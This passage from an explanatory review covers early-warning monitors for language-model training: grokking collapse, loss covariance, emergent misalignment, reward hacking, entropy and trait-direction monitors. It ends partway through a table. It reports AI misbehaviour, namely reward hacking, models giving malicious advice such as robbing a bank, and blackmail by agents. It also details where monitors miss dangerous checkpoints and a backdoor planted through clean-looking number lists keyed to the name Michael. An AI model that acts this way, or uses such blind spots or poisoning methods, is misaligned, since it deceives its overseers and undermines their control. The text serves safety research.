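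A network can also stop generalizing after it has learned to. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) trained two small networks, a digit classifier and a transformer that learned modular addition, far beyond the usual stopping point. Both generalized, but their test accuracy later fell back to chance while training accuracy remained perfect. A monitor that used only the training examples would have missed the loss.

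*Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, by Prakash and Martin, describes a way to detect such a collapse from the weights alone. The method shuffles the entries of each weight matrix, which should leave a spread of singular values close to that of a random matrix. It then looks for values far outside the expected range, which Prakash and Martin call Correlation Traps. It needs neither training nor test data, which would be useful when nobody knows what to test for. However, it detects the onset of the collapse, so it leaves less time to respond than a warning before the onset would.

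### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights around a checkpoint. It comes from singular learning theory. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* explains that this theory treats learning as a passage through phases with different amounts of degeneracy. A solution is degenerate if many changes to the weights leave the loss almost the same.

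To define it, take all nearby weights whose loss is at most ε above the loss at the checkpoint. As ε shrinks, the volume *V* that these weights fill shrinks approximately as a power of ε:

- V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, though in some cases the volume also has a logarithmic factor. With two weights and the loss w₁² + w₂², the allowed region is a disc with area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is only w₁² and the other weight doesn't matter, the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2. If the loss rises quadratically in every direction, λ is *d*/2 for *d* weights. In networks, λ is usually much lower than *d*/2 because many combinations of weights compute the same function.

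Nobody can measure this volume directly in a large network. Researchers instead let the weights wander randomly near the checkpoint and record how much higher the loss is on average. With *n* training examples, a common estimate is

- λ ≈ (*n* / log *n*) × (average nearby loss − loss at the checkpoint)

The coefficient should fall when a network replaces memorized answers with a simpler rule, and it can rise when a model acquires new structure, such as specialized attention heads. Researchers can therefore use it to detect a change in the solution even when the loss has barely moved, and they have used it to divide training into stages. In toy models, it seems to reveal that a transition is under way before this is otherwise obvious, but it isn't clear that it moves early enough to give useful warning. The random wandering also takes many extra passes through the network, so engineers can't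 log the coefficient with as little compute as a norm.

### Critical slowing down

A more general theory of early warning comes from the study of tipping points in physics, ecology and climate. *Universal Early Warning Signals of Phase Transitions in Climate Systems* (2022) points out that the signs of an approaching transition are similar across very different systems. The best-known sign is critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances.

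Let *x* be the distance of a weight from the minimum of the loss, and *k* the curvature there. Near the minimum, the weight moves according to

- dx/dt = −kx, which gives x(t) = x(0) · e^(−kt)

The curvature acts as a restoring force. A disturbance shrinks to 37 percent of its size after a time of 1/*k*. If random differences between batches keep disturbing the weight with strength *s*, its position varies around the minimum with

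- variance = s² / (2k)

When *k* falls from 1 to 0.1, recovery takes ten times as long, the variance grows tenfold, and the correlation between values one unit of time apart rises from 0.37 to 0.90. An engineer could watch for any of these changes before the minimum disappears and the weights move elsewhere.

Because training steps are finite, larger fluctuations can mean either that the restoring force is weakening or that the steps nearly overshoot, as they do in healthy runs at the edge of stability. As in the example of overshooting, a step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − η*k*. The variance is then proportional to 1/[η*k*(2 − η*k*)], which is 5.3 times as high at both η*k* = 0.1 and η*k* = 1.9 as at η*k* = 1. The correlation between successive values distinguishes the two cases. It is 0.9 at η*k* = 0.1, where the force is weak and values tend to stay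 on the same side of the minimum, and −0.9 at η*k* = 1.9, where the steps nearly overshoot and values tend to alternate sides.

### Jumps between two minima

Some transitions need not produce any slowing down. Consider the loss

- (x² − 1)²/4 + hx

When *h* is zero, the minima at −1 and 1 are equally good, and both have a curvature of 2. The left minimum is better when *h* is slightly positive and the right one when it is slightly negative, so the better solution changes sides at *h* = 0 while the curvature stays at about 2. If noise then carries the weight over the barrier between the minima, the weight's fluctuations beforehand will have looked normal.

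Slowing down would appear only if the weight stayed in the worse minimum until that minimum disappeared, at an *h* of about ±0.385, where the curvature falls to zero. Whether a jump comes with warning therefore depends partly on the noise level, because strong noise triggers the jump long before the minimum flattens.

*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) argues that grokking can happen in this way. In its simplified networks, weight decay creates separate stable states, and a model stuck in a low-accuracy state escapes through the noise of training. The escape time τ depends on the batch size *B* and the learning rate η:

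- log τ ∝ B/η

If an escape typically takes 1,000 steps, doubling the batch size would raise this to about a million, ignoring constant factors. The formula predicts a typical waiting time, not when a particular run will escape, so it is useful for choosing settings but of little help to an engineer waiting for a change in one run.

*Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent* (2022), by contrast, treats grokking as a second-order transition, the kind that critical slowing down should precede. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* cites some researchers who consider grokking a first-order transition, which is a jump between separate states, and others who consider it a slow, glass-like relaxation with no phase transition. Researchers haven't settled the question even for small networks that learn modular addition, so they can't yet tell from theory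 whether warning signs should appear before a large language model gains a new ability.

### Watching which losses move together

*Early warning signals for capabilities during training*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong signed "Max" that summarizes a preprint, proposes detecting such changes with a statistic that takes little compute. The method rests on the idea that a new ability should affect many examples at once. When the optimizer begins to move in a direction that matters for the ability, the losses on those examples should fluctuate together, perhaps before any of them falls noticeably.

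The method works as follows:

1. An engineer chooses a probe set of *n* examples.
2. At regular intervals during training, the program runs the model on the probe set and stores the loss on each example.
3. Over a sliding window of recent measurements, it computes the covariance of every pair of losses. This gives an *n* × *n* matrix, which the post calls the 2-datapoint reduced density matrix.
4. It finds the matrix's eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ and tracks two numbers:
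   - spectral heat capacity = the variance of the eigenvalues
   - participation ratio = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

The participation ratio is the effective number of independent patterns in the fluctuations. It equals *n* when all *n* eigenvalues are equal and 1 when only one eigenvalue is above zero.

With three probe examples, suppose each loss has a variance of 1 and the losses fluctuate independently. The covariance matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Now suppose the losses begin to move together, with a covariance of 0.8 for every pair. The matrix becomes

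- (1, 0.8, 0.8)
- (0.8, 1, 0.8)
- (0.8, 0.8, 1)

The pattern in which all three losses rise and fall together has an eigenvalue of 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. The other two eigenvalues are both 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The table compares these cases with a third, in which the losses stay independent but one example becomes much noisier.

| Window | Eigenvalues | Spectral heat capacity | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
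| Independent losses | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Losses moving together | 2.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.28 | 1.32 |
| One noisy example | 9, 1, 1 | 14.2 | 1.46 |

In the second row, the heat capacity has risen although the average loss and the variance of each loss could be unchanged. An ordinary loss curve would not show this kind of change. But the third row has a much higher heat capacity without any coordination, so a single erratic example could set off a false alarm. Scaling every loss to the same variance would remove this problem, but it would also hide real growth in the fluctuations.

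The two statistics are also closely related. If *m* is the average eigenvalue, then

- spectral heat capacity = m² × (*n* / participation ratio − 1)

The heat capacity can therefore rise because the losses fluctuate more overall, because fewer patterns account for the fluctuations, or both. According to the post, the order of the changes gives information about the transition. If the heat capacity rises first, training is passing through a bottleneck in which one direction dominates. If the participation ratio rises first, several directions are loosening at once. The formula allows both to rise together only if the overall fluctuations have grown, so an engineer should log *m* as well.

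Shared trends may also cause false alarms. When the learning rate decays, the loss on nearly all text tends to fall, so the losses on the probe set fall together. Unless the program removes this trend, one eigenvalue will dominate even though the model may not be learning anything new. The window also needs many measurements. With 1,000 examples and 50 measurements, at most 49 eigenvalues can be above zero, so even independent losses would give unequal eigenvalues.

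These measurements require little computation. A probe set of 1,000 sequences of 8,192 tokens contains about 8.2 million tokens. *K2-Horizon* trained a 3.7-billion-parameter model on batches of 19.9 million tokens. For that model, a forward pass on the probe set would take about 14 percent as much computation as a training step, so measuring every 50 steps would add about 0.3 percent to the run's total computation.

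### The tests and the choice of probe set

The post reports that the heat capacity worked as an early signal, without any tuning, in four settings:

- linear networks with several layers, which learn one pattern after another
- grokking
- the formation of induction heads
- emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones

The tests cover an impressive range of settings, and the last is the most relevant to safety. But nearly all of them used transitions that the researchers already knew about and could reproduce. The researchers located the transition first, then checked where the heat capacity spiked relative to it. Such a test shows that the statistic can move before a transition, but it doesn't measure the false-alarm rate.

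Some of the warnings may also detect a change already in progress. The post acknowledges that a jump between separate minima need not give any warning, but it reports success on one such transition in linear networks. According to the post, the network first turns toward a new direction, which makes the losses fluctuate together, and improves only after moving far enough along that direction. The signal therefore precedes the visible improvement but not the start of the transition. It could still be useful if the remaining steps leave time to respond.

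The most important limitation, which the post stresses, is that the method can detect a change only if it affects the loss on the examples chosen for the probe set. A probe set of news articles might show no change while a model learned to find security flaws in software. In small tasks such as modular addition, a random sample covers most of what the network could learn, so the problem hardly arises. The training text of a large language model is far more varied, and a small random sample could easily miss a rare but dangerous skill.

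This limits how widely the method applies. An engineer needs some idea of which examples an ability would affect, but doesn't need to know how the ability works. The progress measures for modular addition do require that knowledge.

### A large drop without a loss spike

A model's test scores can drop sharply without a loss spike. The 3.7-billion-parameter *K2-Horizon* model temporarily lost about 28 points on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, and about 15 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

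The probabilities of the correct answers should have stayed nearly the same at the affected checkpoint if only the format of the model's answers changed, and fallen if the model lost ability.

Either way, the training loss was a poor measure for showing the change. If a shift in answer format affects one token in 10,000 and raises the loss on that token by 3 nats, the average loss rises by only 0.0003 nats. In the example from the largest *K2-Horizon* model, the spike detector triggered only at a rise of about 0.06 nats, 200 times as much.

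The episode is a strong counterexample to relying on the loss, but it doesn't show that every internal statistic would have missed the change. The loss-covariance method might have detected it if the probe set had contained questions and answers in the format of the tests, but probably not if it had contained ordinary web text.

Researchers could partly check this, because the K2 Team has released checkpoints and logs from every training stage. But *K2-Horizon* says the checkpoints kept for evaluation are usually 5,000 steps apart. At that spacing, the drop could have lasted from a few steps to almost 10,000. A window of 20 measurements would cover about 100,000 steps, which is longer than any of the model's later pretraining stages. To test whether the losses began to move together before the drop, researchers would have to resume training from an earlier checkpoint and measure the losses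 on the probe set every few dozen steps.

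## Internal signs of misalignment and reward hacking during training

Researchers have tracked changes in a model's behavior most closely in emergent misalignment, one of the four settings in which the loss-covariance method gave an early signal. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad example makes it misbehave on unrelated topics. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, specialized dataset. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 by training GPT-4o on insecure code. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), such models gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in settings unrelated to code. Models trained on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material, did not behave this way.

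Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by training models on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. A GPT-4o model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

A second model usually judges the answers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, for example, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) asked each tested checkpoint eight harmless questions, 50 times each. The judge scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that the measured rate of misalignment depends on the judge, the threshold and the questions, and that a model that has only lost knowledge can look misaligned.

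The measured lead time of an internal signal also depends on how sensitive the behavioural test is. A checkpoint that misbehaves 0.5 percent of the time has a 13 percent chance of giving no misaligned answers in a sample of 400, so the signal can seem to precede misbehaviour that had already begun but that the test missed.

### Gradient peaks and turning weights

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest setting that still shows the effect. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them, called an adapter. In a rank-1 adapter, the correction to a weight matrix is the product of one column and one row of numbers, so researchers can follow the direction of a single vector through training. Wang and colleagues report that this work found the effect in models as small as half a billion parameters,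 and that 14-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time while staying coherent.

To detect a change of direction, Turner and colleagues compared the vector *v* at step *t* with its values five steps earlier and five steps later:

- turn = cosine similarity of (vₜ₋₅ − vₜ) and (vₜ₊₅ − vₜ)

The value is −1 if the vector moves in a straight line, 0 if it turns at a right angle and 1 if it goes back the way it came. A live monitor could compute it only after a delay of five steps. Random wandering also brings the value to about 0, so a peak may mean only that the vector has nearly stopped moving. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) summarizes the result: the model learned the direction for misalignment within a narrow window of steps, and the change appeared in both the weights and the answers. On this account, the turn happens along with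 the change in behavior, so it gives little or no warning.

Arnold and Lörch (2025) reported an earlier signal. They described the change in a model's answers using order parameters, which in physics are numbers used to distinguish two phases. Their order parameters were traits described in plain English. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems*, the model's behavior changed well after the gradient norm peaked.

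The peak in gradient norm is the best evidence that a change in an ordinary training statistic can precede misalignment, but it may have had little to do with misalignment itself. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that alignment accounted for only about 3 percent of the total change in behaviour that Arnold and Lörch measured, and that it deteriorated last, after the model's style and persona had shifted. The gradient norm may have peaked because the model was learning a new way of writing. If so, harmless fine-tuning that changes a model's style could produce the same peak.

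Rao and colleagues tested both signals again on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, using 6,000 financial questions that each had a risky and a safe answer. They trained the model in three phases of about 700 steps, alternating between risky and safe answers. They tried both orders, with a rank-1 adapter and a larger one. The safe phases served as a benign control.

The gradient norm's only clear peak was near step 200, and the researchers consider it spurious. The turn measure also peaked near step 200 in the first risky phase, but not in the later phases. Neither peak coincided with the increase in misaligned answers, which became much more common as soon as training on risky advice began. The adapter's direction also swung back and forth during the safe phases, so an alarm based on it would have gone off during harmless training.

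The gradient norm was generally lower in the safe phases than in the risky ones. An engineer could use this difference only with a matching safe run for comparison. The difference may also just reflect how familiar the safe answers were to the model.

This failure to replicate is serious but not decisive. The evidence comes mainly from one model and one dataset, and the gradient norms came from the larger adapter. The researchers also appear to have compared turns in the rank-1 adapter with misaligned answers from the larger one.

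Their measure of behavior was also unreliable. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment so thoroughly that further risky training could not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched their lengths, the model became misaligned again.

### Misalignment after the task is learned

Schreiber and Goldstein ran the broadest test of timing. They fine-tuned 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and on secure code, with two random seeds each. They counted a model as emergently misaligned only if the insecure version scored significantly worse than the secure one. Two models met this standard with both seeds, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others met it with one seed.

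At the last checkpoint where the seven affected runs did not differ significantly from the secure version, the models had learned, on average, 93 percent of what they would learn about writing insecure code. With one seed, the largest model reached 93 percent by step 8 of 40, and its alignment then deteriorated sharply.

Misalignment may have begun somewhat earlier than these figures suggest, because a small difference can be real without being statistically significant. Still, the result counts against alarms based on the training loss, because just before misalignment became measurable, most of these runs would have looked like successful fine-tuning that was almost finished.

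The order also depends on the data. All 12 models trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, on average after they had learned only 39 percent of the task. No checkpoint was normally aligned and had also learned at least 90 percent of the task.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained mostly 32-billion-parameter Qwen models and found that misalignment usually increased as the loss on the narrow training data fell. They also tried five learning-rate schedules on risky financial advice, hoping to find one that taught the model the advice without making it broadly misaligned. None produced a clearly better-behaved model at a similar or lower loss. An alarm for low training loss would flag these models, but also every harmless run that learned its task well.

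### Rewards and how models exploit them

In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and the optimizer makes high-scoring answers more likely. When no program can check the answers, developers often base the score on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to score the preferred answer higher. If it gives two answers the rewards r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is

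- 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

The language model then trains to increase its reward, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point:

- reward − β log(current probability of the answer / original probability)

Reward hacking occurs when the model raises its score by exploiting errors in the reward model. Typical examples are repetitive or needlessly cautious answers. The logged reward can't show when this is happening. In simulations for *InfoRM* (2024), a 1.4-billion-parameter model's reward kept rising late in training while its score from a larger reference model fell.

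Reward hacking and emergent misalignment are related. When Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini with rewards for wrong answers, it became more broadly misaligned as training progressed.

### Energy loss and outlying answers

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, propose a signal from the model's final layer. For each token, they add up the absolute values of the numbers entering the layer and subtract the same sum for the numbers leaving it:

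- energy loss = ‖input‖₁ − ‖output‖₁

If the input is (3, −2, 1) and the output is (2, −1, 1), the energy loss is 6 − 4 = 2. The researchers average this over all tokens in an answer. Energy loss is unrelated to the training loss.

Energy loss rose gradually throughout reinforcement learning in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. After training, answers that GPT-4 had labelled as reward hacking showed a larger increase than normal answers from the same model. Energy loss can therefore distinguish the two kinds of answer within a model, but this comparison doesn't show how early it would warn of hacking. Because energy loss also rises during ordinary training, an engineer would need to know how large a rise is excessive. Comparing answers from the same model doesn't replace a control run in which no hacking occurs.

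The researchers also subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever energy loss moved away from its original level, and hacking became rare. On one set of test questions, GPT-4 preferred the resulting 8-billion-parameter model 51 percent of the time and a model trained with the usual penalty 20 percent of the time. This suggests that limiting energy loss helps, although the energy-loss penalty also keeps the model closer to its starting point, which could explain part of the benefit.

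*InfoRM* looks for hacking in the reward model instead. Its reward model compresses each answer into a short vector meant to keep only what matters for human preferences. The Cluster Separation Index then measures how far the answers have moved:

1. The program groups the current model's answers into clusters of similar vectors.
2. For each cluster, it finds the distance *d* from the cluster's centre to the nearest answer from the original model.
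3. It multiplies *d* by the number of answers in the cluster and adds up the results.

If 100 answers form a cluster of 90 at a distance of 0.1 and a cluster of 10 at a distance of 5, the index is (90 × 0.1) + (10 × 5) = 59, of which the small, distant cluster contributes 50.

In a run with a 7-billion-parameter model and a standard reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. It stayed much lower in a run with the paper's own reward model. The jump coincided with the appearance of outlying answers, but the index measures outlying answers, so this is almost guaranteed and isn't evidence that the index gives advance warning. The method also needs the paper's reward model, because outliers in ordinary reward models are only weakly connected to hacking.

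A later version by Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, makes the threshold easier to interpret. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much the original answers vary in each direction. If those answers have mean μ and covariance Σ, the squared distance of a new answer *z* is

- (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

If vectors are normally distributed, we can calculate how often each distance should occur. The program flags any answer farther out than 99 percent of the original answers should be, and tracks the share of answers it flags. If nothing has changed, that share should be about 1 percent. The researchers studied four language models and 15 datasets, and they propose stopping training early when the share rises. They report that normal answers stay close to the original ones. However, a model that had legitimately learned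 to answer in a new way could also trigger the alarm.

### Policy entropy

Developers also train reasoning models with rewards that a program can verify, such as a reward for correctly answering a mathematics problem. In these runs, they commonly track policy entropy, which is the model's output entropy averaged over the tokens it generates. In reinforcement learning, a model that chooses actions is called a policy.

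Attention entropy can collapse without policy entropy collapsing, and vice versa. For example, a head can attend to a single token while the model still spreads probability across many possible next tokens.

In policy entropy collapse, a model puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) explains that the model then stops exploring new lines of reasoning and may settle on a poor solution too early. Models with deeper collapse were also less well calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy less closely. The collapse came mainly from reinforcing tokens in answers that earned better-than-expected rewards.

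Cui and colleagues (2025) fitted a simple relation between policy entropy *H* and performance *R*, which *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives as

- R = −a·e^H + b

The constants *a* and *b* come from fitting the curve to a run. Performance rises as entropy falls, reaching a maximum of *b* − *a* at zero entropy. According to the curve, a model that starts at 0.6 nats has made 87 percent of its possible improvement by the time entropy reaches 0.1. An engineer could therefore use falling entropy to predict when progress will stall.

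The relation doesn't show whether the reward measures the right thing, because a model that earned its reward by hacking could follow the same curve. Falling entropy is also a normal part of successful training here, so it can't serve as a warning by itself.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes conflicting findings on whether entropy affects performance. It explains that entropy tends to fall when training rewards answers the model was already likely to give, and to rise when training rewards unlikely answers.

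Policy entropy can change even when the reward contains no information. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with random rewards, averaging three runs per setting. Entropy rose or fell depending on the clipping thresholds, which limit how much an update can change a token's probability. A change in entropy during training might therefore reflect only the choice of thresholds.

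Recent runs show that low entropy alone is weak evidence of a training problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as it stopped exploring. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), one training method drove entropy close to zero early on, yet the final 7-billion-parameter model solved 71 percent of the problems on a mathematics test.

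Another method in the same comparison caused a far worse failure. Between steps 3,600 and 4,000, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy dropped from 60.8 to 0.2 percent. Its answers grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a properly marked final answer fell from 95 to 1 percent. A log of answer lengths would have shown the failure, but it isn't clear from these numbers whether it would have done so before accuracy fell.

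### Directions for a named trait

Targeted monitors start from a trait that developers want to detect. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as being evil. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a program can derive this vector from a description of the trait. Developers can monitor how far a model's activations move in that direction. They can also add the vector during fine-tuning, so that fitting the training data doesn't require a shift in the model's own activations along it.

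*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, by Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, uses similar directions for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. The researchers construct each direction from the model as it was before fine-tuning:

1. They write five instructions that ask the model to show the trait and five that ask for the opposite.
2. They combine each instruction with 30 questions and record the activations of one layer at the last token of the prompt. This gives 150 vectors for each side.
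3. They subtract the average vector for the opposite from the average vector for the trait and rescale the result to length one.

At each checkpoint, the monitor runs the model on 115 neutral prompts, averages the activations and measures how far the average has moved along each of the seven directions. The model doesn't need to generate any text. A persona vector differs slightly because it comes from the activations of generated answers, filtered for the trait.

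Wang and colleagues found their directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each activation vector into a few features from a large learned collection. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and looked for features that became more active. One, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, normally activates on quotes from morally questionable characters. Its change in activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from those trained on correct data. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better, which is good evidence that the feature helps cause misalignment.

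The feature was already more active when 5 percent of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the model gave no misaligned answers in the behavioural test at that level. Misaligned answers appeared at 25 percent bad data for health advice and 75 percent for code. These results compare separately trained models with different shares of bad data, so they don't show how many training steps of warning the feature would give.

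The researchers first picked the feature from 2.1 million by examining models they knew to be misaligned. When they searched again using only the fine-tuning data, it was still among the 100 features whose activity had risen most. An engineer who didn't know what to look for would still have to work out which of these 100 mattered. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, even though that model scored zero on the main misalignment test. This is an encouraging sign that a monitor for one kind of misconduct can respond to another.

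Misalignment directions don't transfer well from one model to another. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) subtracted these directions from models' activations and compared the effect with that of control directions. In a Qwen model, subtracting the model's own direction reduced misaligned answers from 70 to 32 out of 115, and each of the three controls had less than half that effect. The model's own direction passed these control tests in three of four models. All six transfers tested between models failed at least one, usually because a random direction worked at least half as well as the transferred one.

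A monitor can also compare weight updates with a known direction. Fierro and Roger (2025), as cited by Schreiber and Goldstein, detected emergent misalignment this way during training, though so far only in 7-billion-parameter models.

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, trained classifiers on sparse-autoencoder features from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The classifiers learned to distinguish a version of each model fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking from a benign control. The researchers then tested them on four new versions of each model, whose training data contained 5 to 90 percent hacking examples. The classifiers' agreement with GPT-4o's judgments ranged from 0.76 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

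In the paper, "early" refers to the signal's position within an answer. The signal was strongest near the start of the reasoning in the Llama model and near the end in the Qwen model. The experiment therefore does not show how many training steps of warning the signal would give. The models also learned hacking from written examples, which may leave different traces than discovering it through reinforcement learning.

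### Both kinds of monitor on the same runs

Nghiem and colleagues made the best direct comparison of whole-model statistics and targeted monitors. They fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on three datasets not used for calibration, with three seeds each. The 36 runs gave 468 checkpoints. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6 percent of its answers were misaligned, and 217 did. For each monitor, the researchers had fitted a statistical model that predicted the percentage of misaligned answers from the monitor's readings.

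| What the monitor measures | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Persona vector for "evil" | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Size of the weight change, by layer | 17.1% | 10.8% |
| Size of the weight change, total | 50.2% | 16.7% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The trait directions did best by a wide margin, and the training loss was nearly useless. But the size of the change in activations, a whole-model statistic, detected about three-quarters of the dangerous checkpoints with few false alarms. Measuring the weight change in each layer separately also worked much better than using one total for the whole model, possibly because the relevant change is confined to a few layers.

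The ranking depends partly on the statistical model. The trait monitor's result comes from a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. With a simpler linear method, the same seven directions missed 16.6 percent of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 21.1 percent of safe ones, making them less accurate overall than a random forest using the size of the activation change. However, a random forest using seven random directions missed 43.9 percent of dangerous checkpoints, so the choice of traits helped.

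The researchers calibrated all the monitors on labelled examples, which they produced by fine-tuning each model 12 times on other datasets and having GPT-4o grade the answers from 13 checkpoints of each run. A developer can spread this work over many similar fine-tuning runs, but could hardly do it for a single large pretraining run.

None of this gave much advance warning. The trait monitor's median lead time was zero. Its longest average lead was 10 steps, or one checkpoint interval, for risky financial advice in the Llama model. All five of its false alarms came in runs that later became dangerous, so they could also count as early warnings. It raised none in the 12 runs that stayed safe.

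In a separate experiment with a stricter benign control, the researchers trained the four models on either dangerous advice about extreme sports or harmless answers to the same questions, again with three seeds each. In the Llama model, harmless training moved the activations along the seven directions 72 percent as far as dangerous training did, yet almost none of the resulting answers were misaligned. An alarm based on distance alone could easily misclassify either kind of training. The trait monitor, which also uses the pattern across the seven directions, missed 6.2 percent of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9 percent of the safe ones.

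The trait monitor was much less reliable outside the conditions it was calibrated for. When the researchers updated all the weights instead of a small adapter, it missed about 22 percent of dangerous checkpoints, because the activations moved as far in 10 steps as they had in about 60 with the adapter. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a monitor calibrated on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint. Recalibrating on that model reduced the misses to 16 percent. Recalibration did not make the monitor reliable for models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began.

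## Whether whole-model statistics can serve as safety monitors

The trait monitor worked because researchers had a chosen set of traits to look for and labelled examples of the misbehaviour. They have neither for a harmful change that nobody has foreseen, so some hope that whole-model statistics could reveal any important change inside a model, including a dangerous one.

Advocates of using whole-model statistics as safety monitors compare the practice to monitoring nuclear reactor vessels. Neutrons slowly make a vessel's steel brittle, so engineers calculate how fast this should happen and attach sensors that pick up the sound waves from a growing crack. For AI, advocates ask only for a measurement that takes little computation and shows developers when to test a model more closely.

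The case for such monitors rests on five premises:

1. A safety-relevant change reorganizes part of the network.
2. The reorganization shows in a statistic that isn't aimed at it.
3. It shows there before behavioural tests on checkpoints would reveal it.
4. Engineers can tell it apart from ordinary learning.
5. The relation still holds in larger models and new architectures.

If each of the five premises had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about one in three.

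### Whether a dangerous change reorganizes anything

A new skill helps with many examples at once, so it plausibly needs a new mechanism that those examples share. Induction heads and the trigonometric method for modular addition both fit this pattern.

But a model's behaviour can change without the model learning a new skill. In its April 2026 risk update on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic lists misbehaviour that a model learns in pretraining and that later training fails to suppress. The company believes this is the root cause of blackmail by Claude models acting as agents. Later training could make such behaviour more likely just by changing when the model uses an ability it already has.

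Slow changes can also be hard to detect. Advocates give the example of a hospital triage assistant that keeps learning while in use. During flu season it sees so many respiratory cases that it starts to misread rare heart problems, while its overall accuracy stays high. If the drift takes 100,000 steps at an even pace and a monitor compares the weights with those from 500 steps earlier, each comparison captures only 0.5 percent of the drift. A comparison with a fixed early checkpoint would capture all of it, but also everything else the model had learned since.

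Advocates can answer that scheduled tests suit slow changes. A test every 5,000 steps gives developers 20 chances to notice this drift, if the tests include rare heart cases. Abrupt changes are more likely to fall between two tests, and also more likely to involve a reorganization.

### A backdoor that clean data creates

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that depends on a trigger, that is unusually easy to overlook. The researchers told an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German words. When the researchers fine-tuned the original model on these "poisoned" examples alone, it never answered in German. When they fine-tuned it on the same examples plus 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users,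 it answered in German 72 percent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

The same method can transmit harmful behaviour. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to misbehave only for a user named Michael and used it to generate the number lists. After fine-tuning on 300,000 of its lists for Michael, 13.5 percent of answers to prompts with that name were misaligned. The rate peaked at about 75 percent when the training data mixed lists for Michael with lists for other users.

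Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. Every poisoned example contains both the number task and the name, so the German trait could belong to either. Training attaches it mostly to the task, which ordinary conversations don't contain. The clean examples show the task without the trait, which leaves the name as the explanation. With *n*ₚ poisoned and *n*꜀ clean examples, the share of the trait that the model attaches to the name is

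- L = 1 / [1 + c/*n*ₚ + c/(a + q·*n*꜀)]

Here *q* is 1 if the clean examples match the poisoned ones apart from the name and 0 if they are unrelated. The constants *a* and *c* set how strongly training resists attaching the trait to the task and to the name. With the researchers' illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the share is 3 percent for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76 percent after adding 100,000 matching clean ones.

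On this account, the model could already write German and learns only when to use it. The change inside the model was still large for prompts with the trigger. The researchers measured this change near the end of the network, as the length of the average difference between the activations of two fine-tuned models and those of the original model.

| Fine-tuning data | German answers to Michael | Shift with Michael | Shift with other names |
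|---|---|---|---|
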